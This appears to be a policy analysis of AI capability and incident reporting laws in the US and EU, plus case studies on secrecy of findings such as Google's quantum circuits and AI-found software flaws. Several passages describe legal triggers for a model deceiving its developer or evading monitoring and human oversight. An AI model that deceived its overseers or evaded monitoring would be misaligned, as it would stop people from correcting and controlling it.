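A developer can drop its promise to publish the size of a danger. By July 2026, Anthropic's policy no longer included its pledge to notify the US government, and Google's pledge does not cover dangers that the company thinks it has already dealt with. Supporters of a legal duty expect this, because the companies that decide whether to report also have the most to lose from reporting. A report can delay a product or alarm customers, and a rival that keeps quiet avoids both. If every company had to report, those that did so honestly would be at less of a disadvantage.

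Legislators from both parties have argued for making reports mandatory. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the findings that open California's law on the most powerful AI models. The legislators acknowledged that the large companies had adopted safety policies voluntarily, but wrote that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), a Democratic senator from California compares AI to social media, where Congress let companies regulate themselves. Under a legal duty, agencies could also compare reports that arrived in the same form, and an employee who wanted to send bad news could tell a reluctant manager that the company had no choice.

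A duty to report can make companies less willing to test. A company can't report a danger it hasn't found, so its lawyers may prefer fewer tests, or tests that stop before they give a clear answer. The government could then learn less than it would under a voluntary system. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by also requiring tests or sending in outside evaluators, but both cost more and give officials a larger role inside the company.

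Rules can also go out of date quickly. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, warned in a statement on Capitol Releases against trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place". He prefers a market of independent verifiers. California's law, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure that President Biden's order used in 2023. A company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would not have to report. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

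How much these objections matter depends on what a law makes companies report. Suppose a large American company is testing a model it has not released. The model finds serious flaws in a popular web browser and two operating systems, far faster than the company's experts can. Nobody has stolen the model or used it in an attack, and no one has been harmed. Existing and proposed rules differ on whether the company would have to tell a government.

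### The federal duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing dual-use foundation models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected a model's weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. Until the government had written its own testing guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether the model could find software flaws and write attacks to exploit them. Companies had to report even if they had not released the model and no one had been harmed.

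The duty was easy to remove because it rested on an executive order rather than a new statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months, too short a time to show whether companies would test less if they had to hand over the results.

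### California and New York

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. AGORA's copy of the law lists four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
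- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is harmed, so the company in the example has no incident to report. Even if a spy stole the model the next day, this law would not require the company to report the theft until it led to harm.

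The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that a gang directed step by step might therefore not count, however much damage it did. The law also excludes information that people can already get in a similar form elsewhere, so applying the definition requires comparing what the model provides with what is already available.

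This fits poorly with one of the legislature's reasons for the law. The legislature found that incident reports will help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge, but a capability usually emerges before it injures anyone.

Two other duties in SB 53 partly fill the gap, but they apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, such a company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If the engineers in the example already used the new model to write code, the office might learn something about it this way. However, these assessments cover what could go wrong inside the company, such as a model evading oversight, and need not cover what a criminal could do with the same model.

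The company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it deploys a model, meaning when it makes the model available for others to use. Giving the model to a bank to search the bank's own code would probably count as deployment, although lending it to CAISI for testing would not. A programme like Project Glasswing could therefore make the summary due earlier. The company may black out passages to protect public safety or cybersecurity, but must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

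The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same triggers. It copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so the company would owe no incident report in New York either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

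New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so developers gain less by delaying a formal conclusion. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers will pay the office's costs, which should spare it the funding problems that CAISI has had. Wiley Rein notes that the office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, which may let New York respond to new dangers without waiting for another statute.

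The fines are small. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law cut these to $1 million and $3 million, and California's limit is $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can be fined, because both states reserve these fines for developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of equally powerful models also have to report incidents, but face no fine under these provisions if they don't.

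Neither state has to pass a warning on to the people who could act on it. California's office may send an incident report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, and New York's office may share reports with other government bodies. Neither law provides for telling software maintainers or DNA synthesis companies, so a developer that has filed a report may still need to warn them itself.

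### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Because the Act requires evaluation as well as reporting, a company can't comply by leaving its model untested.

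The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The example involves none of these. If the company meant to sell the model in the EU, it would still have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass the computing threshold. The Commission would then know about a powerful new model, but not necessarily what it could do.

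The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. They also agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and test results by the time they put the model on the EU market.

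Of the requirements in these three regimes, the report on each model comes closest to a compulsory capability report. A signatory in the example would have to describe the model's hacking ability in it, but could submit it on the day of release. If the company had already used the model privately for four months, software makers would have lost four months to prepare.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
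|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | No separate deadline |
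| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Highest fine for a developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
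| Protection for staff | Special rules in the same law | General state employment law | EU whistleblower directive |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. There is much less agreement on requiring them to tell a government what a particular model can do.

### The voluntary review of 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directly addresses cases like the one in the example but leaves the choice to the company. The company could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if it did, offer it to the government for a review of up to 30 days. This review comes before the company shares the model with trusted partners, so the government could learn of the danger earlier than the EU code requires.

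The order published by the White House requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to design this scheme. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others. The agencies measure models against a classified benchmark, which covers only cyber capabilities. The detailed framework was still unpublished in September.

A company may still have good reasons to take part. The government is a major customer for many AI developers, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out, and few of them would want to offend it. The law firm adds that an earlier draft of the order proposed a 90-day review. Even the shorter review can delay a public release by more than 30 days, because the trusted partners usually get access before the public.

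The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme could miss a danger if a major developer declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model were too narrow, or if 30 days were too short to find the problem. Companies that do take part may face probing questions about their training data and model design, and the details they supply could attract hackers. The research service also notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse that the same order created.

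The Federation of American Scientists has published two proposals by Mingyan Liu to strengthen the order. Liu would have government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, check the NSA's decisions on which models qualify. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services for government use. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on the work an organisation does.

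Both changes would make the scheme more credible, but the research centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government, since the Defense Department pays for much of their work. Carnegie Mellon's institute also houses CERT/CC, which Katie Moussouris already thinks has too few analysts. A company could still decline the review, or find that its biological model didn't qualify.

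A separate proposal from the Federation of American Scientists would cover more kinds of danger. Its reporting hub would accept "AI hazards" as well as incidents, using definitions from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident, and the proposal explicitly includes dangerous capabilities. The company in the example could therefore report its model before anyone was harmed.

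### Bills in Congress

None of the federal bills on AI reporting had become law by early December 2026. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June by Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is the one aimed most directly at capabilities. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from his office, says developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. They would have seven days from discovery, and the Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

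The penalties could hurt even a large company. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a summary of the bill, lists fines of up to $2 million per violation, and each further day counts as a new violation. A company that failed to report for 30 days after the deadline could owe $60 million. The bill would also protect reports from public disclosure.

Whether the company in the example would have to report is less clear than the bill's description suggests. The reportable events that PYMNTS lists include attempts by a model to evade human oversight, but a model that finds flaws at its developer's request is not evading oversight. The Commerce Department would set the thresholds after consulting developers and other experts, so the company's duty to report would depend on whether the department included hacking ability. This arrangement lets the department keep the rules up to date, but it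 also gives companies a chance to argue for high thresholds.

The FRONTIER Act has more support in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July with four cosponsors. It grew out of a much longer draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) says that draft would have required companies to report hazards that auditors found. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the July version requires incident reports within 72 hours. Three of its four triggers don't require harm to have occurred, so it would catch many near misses that California's law leaves out. But the triggers still require an incident, so a company that had only discovered a capability might not have to report it.

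The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, which Sara Jacobs published with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, proposes mandatory incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. States could keep stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer from December 2026, reports that the bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. They might see a new model's abilities for themselves, and their presence would make it harder for the company to avoid awkward tests.

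Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get the government's permission before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer. To get permission, the company in the example would presumably have to show what its model could do. If it planned to use the model only internally, it might have no reason to apply, and the government might not learn of the danger until much later.

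Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes another proposal, a bill from Moran and California Democrat Ted Lieu that would require incident reports and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model. Anthropic has privately offered Congress its own draft bill, which would require independent evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

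If an evaluator has the duty to report, the company can't simply keep a bad result to itself. But Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results, and an evaluator that wants to be hired again may still hesitate to report one. The word "imminent" would also exclude many early warnings. A well-guarded model that has harmed nobody may pose no imminent risk, even if several competitors are about to build the same thing. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because its draft would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block models.

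### Where the example has to be reported

The table gives the likely answer for the company in the example under each of the main rules.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Would the company have to report its finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Yes, as a test result |
| California, SB 53 | In force | No incident report. A summary may be due if the company assesses the risks of internal use |
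| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No incident report. A summary may be due if the company assesses the risks of internal use |
| EU AI Act | In force | No incident report, but a notice that the model passes the computing threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Yes, if it has signed, but only by the time of release in the EU |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | No, but it may offer the model for review |
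| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Yes, within seven days, if the department's thresholds cover hacking ability |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Probably not, unless the discovery also involved an incident |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Probably not as an incident, but government evaluators might see it |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | In effect yes, when it applies to release the model |

Current American laws mainly cover incidents. A company that discovers its model is dangerous can keep it for internal use without having to tell any government directly what the model could do if misused. None of the rules in force would require the company to tell the browser's maintainers about the flaws, either.

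California could close much of this gap without writing a new definition. SB 53 already requires large developers to set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to publish how they set them. The state could require developers to send a confidential notice within a few days whenever a model crossed a threshold. This would give companies a reason to set their thresholds high, so someone outside the company would need to review them. But the requirement would probably produce fewer trivial reports than a vague duty to report anything dangerous, which the IAPS researchers feared would bury the important warnings.

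### Protection for staff who report

An employee may want to report a danger that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It bars their employer from punishing them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate, and from using a contract to stop them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

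This protection can apply before anyone is harmed, so it covers some warnings that the company has no duty to give. A tester in the example could go to the attorney general if she reasonably believed the model might carry out a devastating attack by itself. Her claim to protection would be weaker if the model only made human hackers faster, because the law defines cyber risk narrowly.

The law also makes it easier for a dismissed employee to win in court. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief during the case and make the company pay her legal fees. Large developers must also give employees covered by the law an anonymous internal channel for reports, with monthly updates on any investigation. Officers and directors see the reports every quarter,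 except anyone accused in a report.

Staff in other jobs have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, under which they can report violations of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there have only the state's general protections. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but a company that keeps a capability to itself may not have breached the Act. SB 53's special protection also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or software maintainers, so an engineer who warned the browser's maintainers directly could not rely on it.

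## How long withheld details stay secret

A developer who reports a finding privately, by choice or because the law requires it, needs the details to stay secret for a while. Supporters of early private notice and supporters of open publication disagree largely about how long the details will stay secret. A delay fully protects people only if the secret lasts until the repair is finished. If a company can fix a flaw in two weeks and nobody else finds it for a year, secrecy does almost no harm. If the repair takes three years and another team publishes the same result after two months, secrecy helps for only a small part of the repair period, and during those two months it stops honest researchers from checking or improving the work.

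Withheld details can leak, or a patch can reveal them. Even if neither happens, someone else may find the same thing independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. An unusually clear example began in 2026, when Google announced a quantum attack that needed fewer resources than earlier ones but didn't explain how it worked.

### Google's unpublished circuits

Elliptic curve cryptography protects most cryptocurrencies, as well as web traffic, encrypted messages and electronic passports. A user keeps a private key, a very large secret number, and publishes a public key calculated from it. Ordinary computers can't work backwards from the public key to the private one, but a large enough quantum computer could, using Shor's algorithm. Nobody has built such a machine, but engineers want to know how large it would have to be because that affects how soon they must replace the cryptography.

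In mid-2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to cut the resources needed for the attack to about a tenth. He had published similar improvements before. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that this time he met resistance, because some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography before quantum computers were ready, so the details might help attackers more than defenders.

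Google's compromise was to publish the cost of the attack and withhold the method. In their announcement of 31 March 2026, Babbush and Neven wrote that the company had engaged with the US government, but they did not name an agency or say what officials did with the information. The full paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), gives two estimates for breaking the 256-bit keys that Bitcoin and Ethereum use:

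- under 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates;
- under 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

A logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit that engineers would build from hundreds of physical ones, so the number required indicates how large the machine must be. A Toffoli gate is a resource-intensive basic operation, and the number required largely determines how long the attack takes. The fastest earlier design needed roughly twice as many logical qubits and about 200 million Toffoli gates.

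The team expected the attack to need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits on a much larger version of Google's present hardware. If the machine did half of the calculation in advance, it could recover a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect the money before the payment was recorded.

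Babbush and colleagues wanted people to know these numbers because anyone who overestimates how hard an attack would be may put off the repair. They justified withholding the circuits, the exact sequences of operations, by pointing to ordinary practice in computer security, where people who find a flaw often wait longer to publish it if it is hard to fix. But a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, so an unsupported claim from Google that someone could soon break it might do damage even if the claim was false. The team therefore published a zero-knowledge proof to support its numbers.

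### What the proof could show

Google's proof concerned point addition, a calculation that the attack repeats about 28 times and that accounts for most of its cost. The team produced the proof in four steps:

1. It wrote a public program that takes a circuit, counts its qubits and gates, and tests whether it adds points correctly.
2. It published a hash of each secret circuit, which committed it to that circuit.
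3. It ran the program on about nine thousand random inputs. The program generated these from the circuit itself, so the team could not simply choose inputs that the circuit handled well.
4. It used a tool called a zero-knowledge virtual machine to produce a short certificate that the program had run and the circuit had passed. Anyone can check the certificate, but nobody can work out the circuit from it.

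The random tests are strong evidence that the circuit is accurate. If it gave wrong answers on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about one in 10³⁹. The attack still works if the circuit gives a few wrong answers.

*Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, a commentary from the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, notes that the proof does not cover the rest of the attack, whose resource requirements Google inferred with well-known methods. The proof also can't show that anyone will build half a million qubits with low enough error rates. More broadly, the consultancy objects that outsiders can confirm Google's claim but can't check the reasoning around it for mistakes or look for further optimizations that would increase the danger. It called for other teams to reproduce the result.

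Yet the same commentary advised all the firm's clients to start designing new systems with quantum-resistant cryptography immediately. The firm reasoned that switching too early wastes some money, while switching too late could permanently expose secret data. It did not need the circuits to reach this conclusion, so at least one group of defenders could act knowing only the size of the danger.

### A forged proof and a rediscovered method

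Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's test program to forge a proof that seemed to beat Google's. The firm's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that it had made no discovery about quantum computing. One bug let a circuit use Toffoli gates without the program counting them, and another let it perform steps that are impossible on a quantum computer. The forged proof passed Google's check and reported no Toffoli gates, although the circuit used almost six million.

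Google fixed the bugs, and Babbush and colleagues issued a corrected version of the paper on 15 April. The forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims, as Trail of Bits noted. But for about two weeks a fraudster could have used the same bugs to forge proof of a breakthrough and frighten cryptocurrency owners, the kind of false alarm Google had wanted to prevent. A reader who relies on such a proof has to trust the researchers' software instead of their word. Google had published the test program with good documentation, and Trail of Bits credits this openness for its success in finding the bugs.

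The secret lasted two months. On 1 June, by Gidney's account, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits that needed similar resources. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), he described the design in full and released the code. He wrote that he was following the practice of earlier work, which aimed to make results fully reproducible, and left Google's arguments for secrecy aside.

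Others soon went further. Gidney wrote in June that Google's paper had directly led to plans for a public contest on the same problem. In one such contest, ECDSA.Fail, more than a hundred participants used AI agents to improve on one another's circuits. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that by 26 July the best entry had half of Google's score (the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates). The entrants' task was slightly easier than Google's, so the organisers also built a version that would fit into a real attack. The table gives the resources needed for one point addition.

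| Circuit | Made public in 2026 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Details published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | March | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewest gates | March | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Trail of Bits forgery | April | 1,164 | 0 reported, about 6 million used | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | June | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | June | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |
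| ECDSA.Fail, version for a real attack | September | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Yes |

The contest's figures are not strictly comparable with Google's, because the two teams counted some resources differently. Long and colleagues also warn that entrants could keep adjusting a circuit until it drew favorable test inputs. Even so, anyone can now download a circuit about as good as Google's. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both Google's paper and the contest paper, and Gidney reviewed drafts of the contest paper.

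### Gidney's case for publishing openly

Gidney wrote that he and his colleagues "didn't expect the proofs to survive the year". Four months before the announcement, they had published a key idea behind the circuits in a paper on another quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher had read their earlier work and made the connection. Gidney gave three reasons to expect such secrets to get out even when the people who found them haven't already published a key part.

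Announcing that you have a solution but won't share it attracts attention. Quantum computing is a tiny field, so publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Rivals also gain from knowing that a solution exists. Gidney cites George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Criminals and hostile states can also learn from a proof whom to threaten. If working quantum computers already existed, Gidney thinks it would be foolish to announce that you alone knew how to make an attack require far fewer resources. He concluded that "we should just publish openly."

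The best reply is that any useful warning would help rivals by attracting publicity and revealing that a solution exists. Google could have avoided both only by saying nothing, which would have left cryptocurrency owners with an outdated idea of the danger. Full publication would have attracted the same attention and given attackers the method on the first day. Shevlane and Dafoe object to the argument that developers may as well publish because someone else soon will, and their objection applies here too.

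Gidney's point about threats is harder to answer, because open publication removes the reason to threaten anyone. A government or standards body could reduce the danger by publishing the estimate without naming the finder, but people in a small field might guess who it was.

Google's secrecy seems to have done little good or harm in this case. Google aims to replace its own vulnerable cryptography by 2029, so two months of secrecy covered only a small part of the repair. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins lie in vulnerable accounts that their owners have abandoned or can't open. No delay would be long enough to protect that money, because nobody can move it to a safer account. On the other hand, no thief can use the circuits until someone builds a quantum computer that can run them. The result would have mattered far more if the attack had worked on an ordinary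 laptop.

### GPT-2 and a delay without a repair

OpenAI learned in 2019 how hard it is to withhold a model that other groups can build. It announced GPT-2 that February but held back the full version until the last of four releases.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the released version |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model |

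By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month the two Brown University students published their own copy of the largest version, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. The largest version had therefore been unavailable to the public for about six months.

When OpenAI released the last version in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. This is weak evidence that staged release worked, because OpenAI could have seen the same result if the model was harmless or if misuse went unnoticed. The delay did give researchers time to study how convincing people found the text and how well software could detect it. But OpenAI could not withhold the model until a fix was ready, because no patch could stop people from being fooled by fluent fake writing.

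### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers have tried to measure how often software flaws are rediscovered. Much of the early interest came from a dispute over whether governments should keep flaws secret so that their spies can use them. If other people seldom find the same flaw, a government can argue that its silence does little harm. A low rediscovery rate also makes an embargo safer.

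The American research organisation RAND studied a private collection of software flaws that their finders had kept from the software makers. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that an outsider had a 5.7% chance of finding a given flaw within a year, and less than a 1% chance within 90 days. The average flaw in the collection stayed secret for 6.9 years. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, a quarter of the attacks built on such flaws lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted over nine and a half years.

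*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a second study from the same year, found more overlap. Of the more than 2,600 flaws it examined, all reported to software makers, 12.7% had at least two separate finders. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system. For both, over 60% of the second reports arrived within a month of the first, so at least 6% of the Chrome flaws and 13% of the Android flaws had a second finder within a month.

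The first version of the study put the rates for Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher. Some of the supposed duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice, so Herr and colleagues checked the records by hand and published a correction.

The two studies found different rates partly because they looked at different flaws. Sellers and spies try to keep hard-to-find flaws for themselves, while people who report flaws for a reward often search the same popular products at the same time. Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, slides from a talk that drew on both studies, warns that the choice of time interval can also change the rate considerably. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and told no one, so the true rates were probably higher.

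### What AI has changed

In April 2026 Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, told a security mailing list that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws while the embargo was still in force (Lang, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). He offered this as evidence for another contributor's view. That contributor, Jacob Bachmeyer, had argued that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. The next day Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux kernel (the operating system's core), replied in the same thread that his team saw duplicate reports even within the few days it took to merge a fix (Greg KH, 2026).

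The kernel's developers then changed their rules. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that duplicate AI reports had made the private security list almost unmanageable. GamingOnLinux (2026) quotes him as calling bugs found with AI "pretty much by definition not secret". Under the Linux kernel documentation, anyone who finds a bug with AI should now treat it as public, because several researchers often report the same bug on the same day.

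These are the experiences of people who handle the reports, and none of them gives a rate that could be set beside the 2017 figures. Duplicates would increase simply because more people are searching. Controlled tests give a mixed picture:

- *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models weaker than the leading ones could find real flaws that an AI system had already discovered. They could find most of them, though never in a single run. Four attempts with one model found about 12 to 20 more flaws than one attempt did, and using several different models helped further.
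- *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) used six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview and told each model which file to search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none.

Six flaws are too few to estimate a general rate, and a more persistent search might have found others. But the two tests are consistent if how long a flaw stays secret depends on how hard it is to find. Several people may already have found a flaw that a cheap model can find after a few attempts. A flaw that only an unreleased model can find may stay secret until competitors catch up, though that can happen quickly among leading developers. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption in 2026.

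More reassuringly, *SoK* (2026), a November survey of research on AI and software flaws, found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack had not noticeably shortened. Chrome's developers took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders in 2026, compared with 50 days between 2020 and 2023. When a report credited an AI system with finding the flaw, they took 16 to 26 days. A well-staffed project like this still finishes most repairs well within a 90-day embargo, even if others find the same flaw sooner than before.

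### Comparing the secret with the repair

In a simple model, the chance that a secret survives halves every *h* months. If a repair takes *t* months, the chance that the secret lasts until the repair is finished is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). For a 12-month repair, that chance is about 1.6% if *h* is 2 and about 71% if *h* is 24.

The numbers below are illustrative. The last column roughly matches RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, but the two-month column is not an estimate for AI-found flaws.

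| Length of the repair | Chance halves every 2 months | Chance halves every 24 months | Chance halves every 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 71% | 97% | 99.5% |
| 3 months | 35% | 92% | 99% |
| 12 months | 1.6% | 71% | 94% |
| 3 years | Under 0.001% | 35% | 84% |

Suppose a finder wants a 90% chance that a bug stays secret until it is repaired. If the chance that it is still secret halves every 24 months, the repair has to be done within about 16 weeks. If it halves every two months, the repair has to be done within nine days. Many companies can repair a bug in 16 weeks, but few could reliably do it in nine days, which helps to explain why the kernel's developers gave up on private handling for AI-found bugs.

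In the model, a secret ends as soon as a second person finds it, which is too pessimistic. The people who sent duplicate reports to Red Hat and the kernel team were trying to help, and a second honest finder can agree to the same embargo. A delay can also be worthwhile even if the secret gets out early, since everyone who has installed a patch by then is safe.

But the model also assumes a constant monthly risk of rediscovery, and new AI models can raise that risk suddenly. A flaw that only one company's AI model can find may stay secret for half a year, then be found several times in a week after a competitor releases an equally capable model. A developer agreeing on an embargo should therefore ask when others are likely to have a similar model, and try to get the flaw fixed before then.

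## What early notice gave defenders in the 2026 cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day, and each told the US government privately. The weaknesses will take years to repair, and in the autumn of 2026 the companies and the government had to decide how long to keep them secret. The public learned of them on 2 December. This is probably the largest test so far of giving a government early notice, but the parties have said little about it, and most accounts of the months before December rely on anonymous sources.

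### What the companies and agencies have said

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they promptly told the government and consulted officials on what to disclose and when, while stressing the need to move quickly. They said they also tightened security around their strongest models.

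The government had issued two notices first, on 2 December. In one, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, but they still urged industry to upgrade quickly.

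The NSA issued the other notice alone, for the people who own, run or supply the government's most sensitive classified and military networks. It told them to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, according to *Feds*, a news story in The Record (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Its guidance told operators to find and remove several methods that the government has not approved for these networks, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies rely on. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken those methods. As a stopgap, operators could use larger versions of older algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, on systems they could not yet upgrade.

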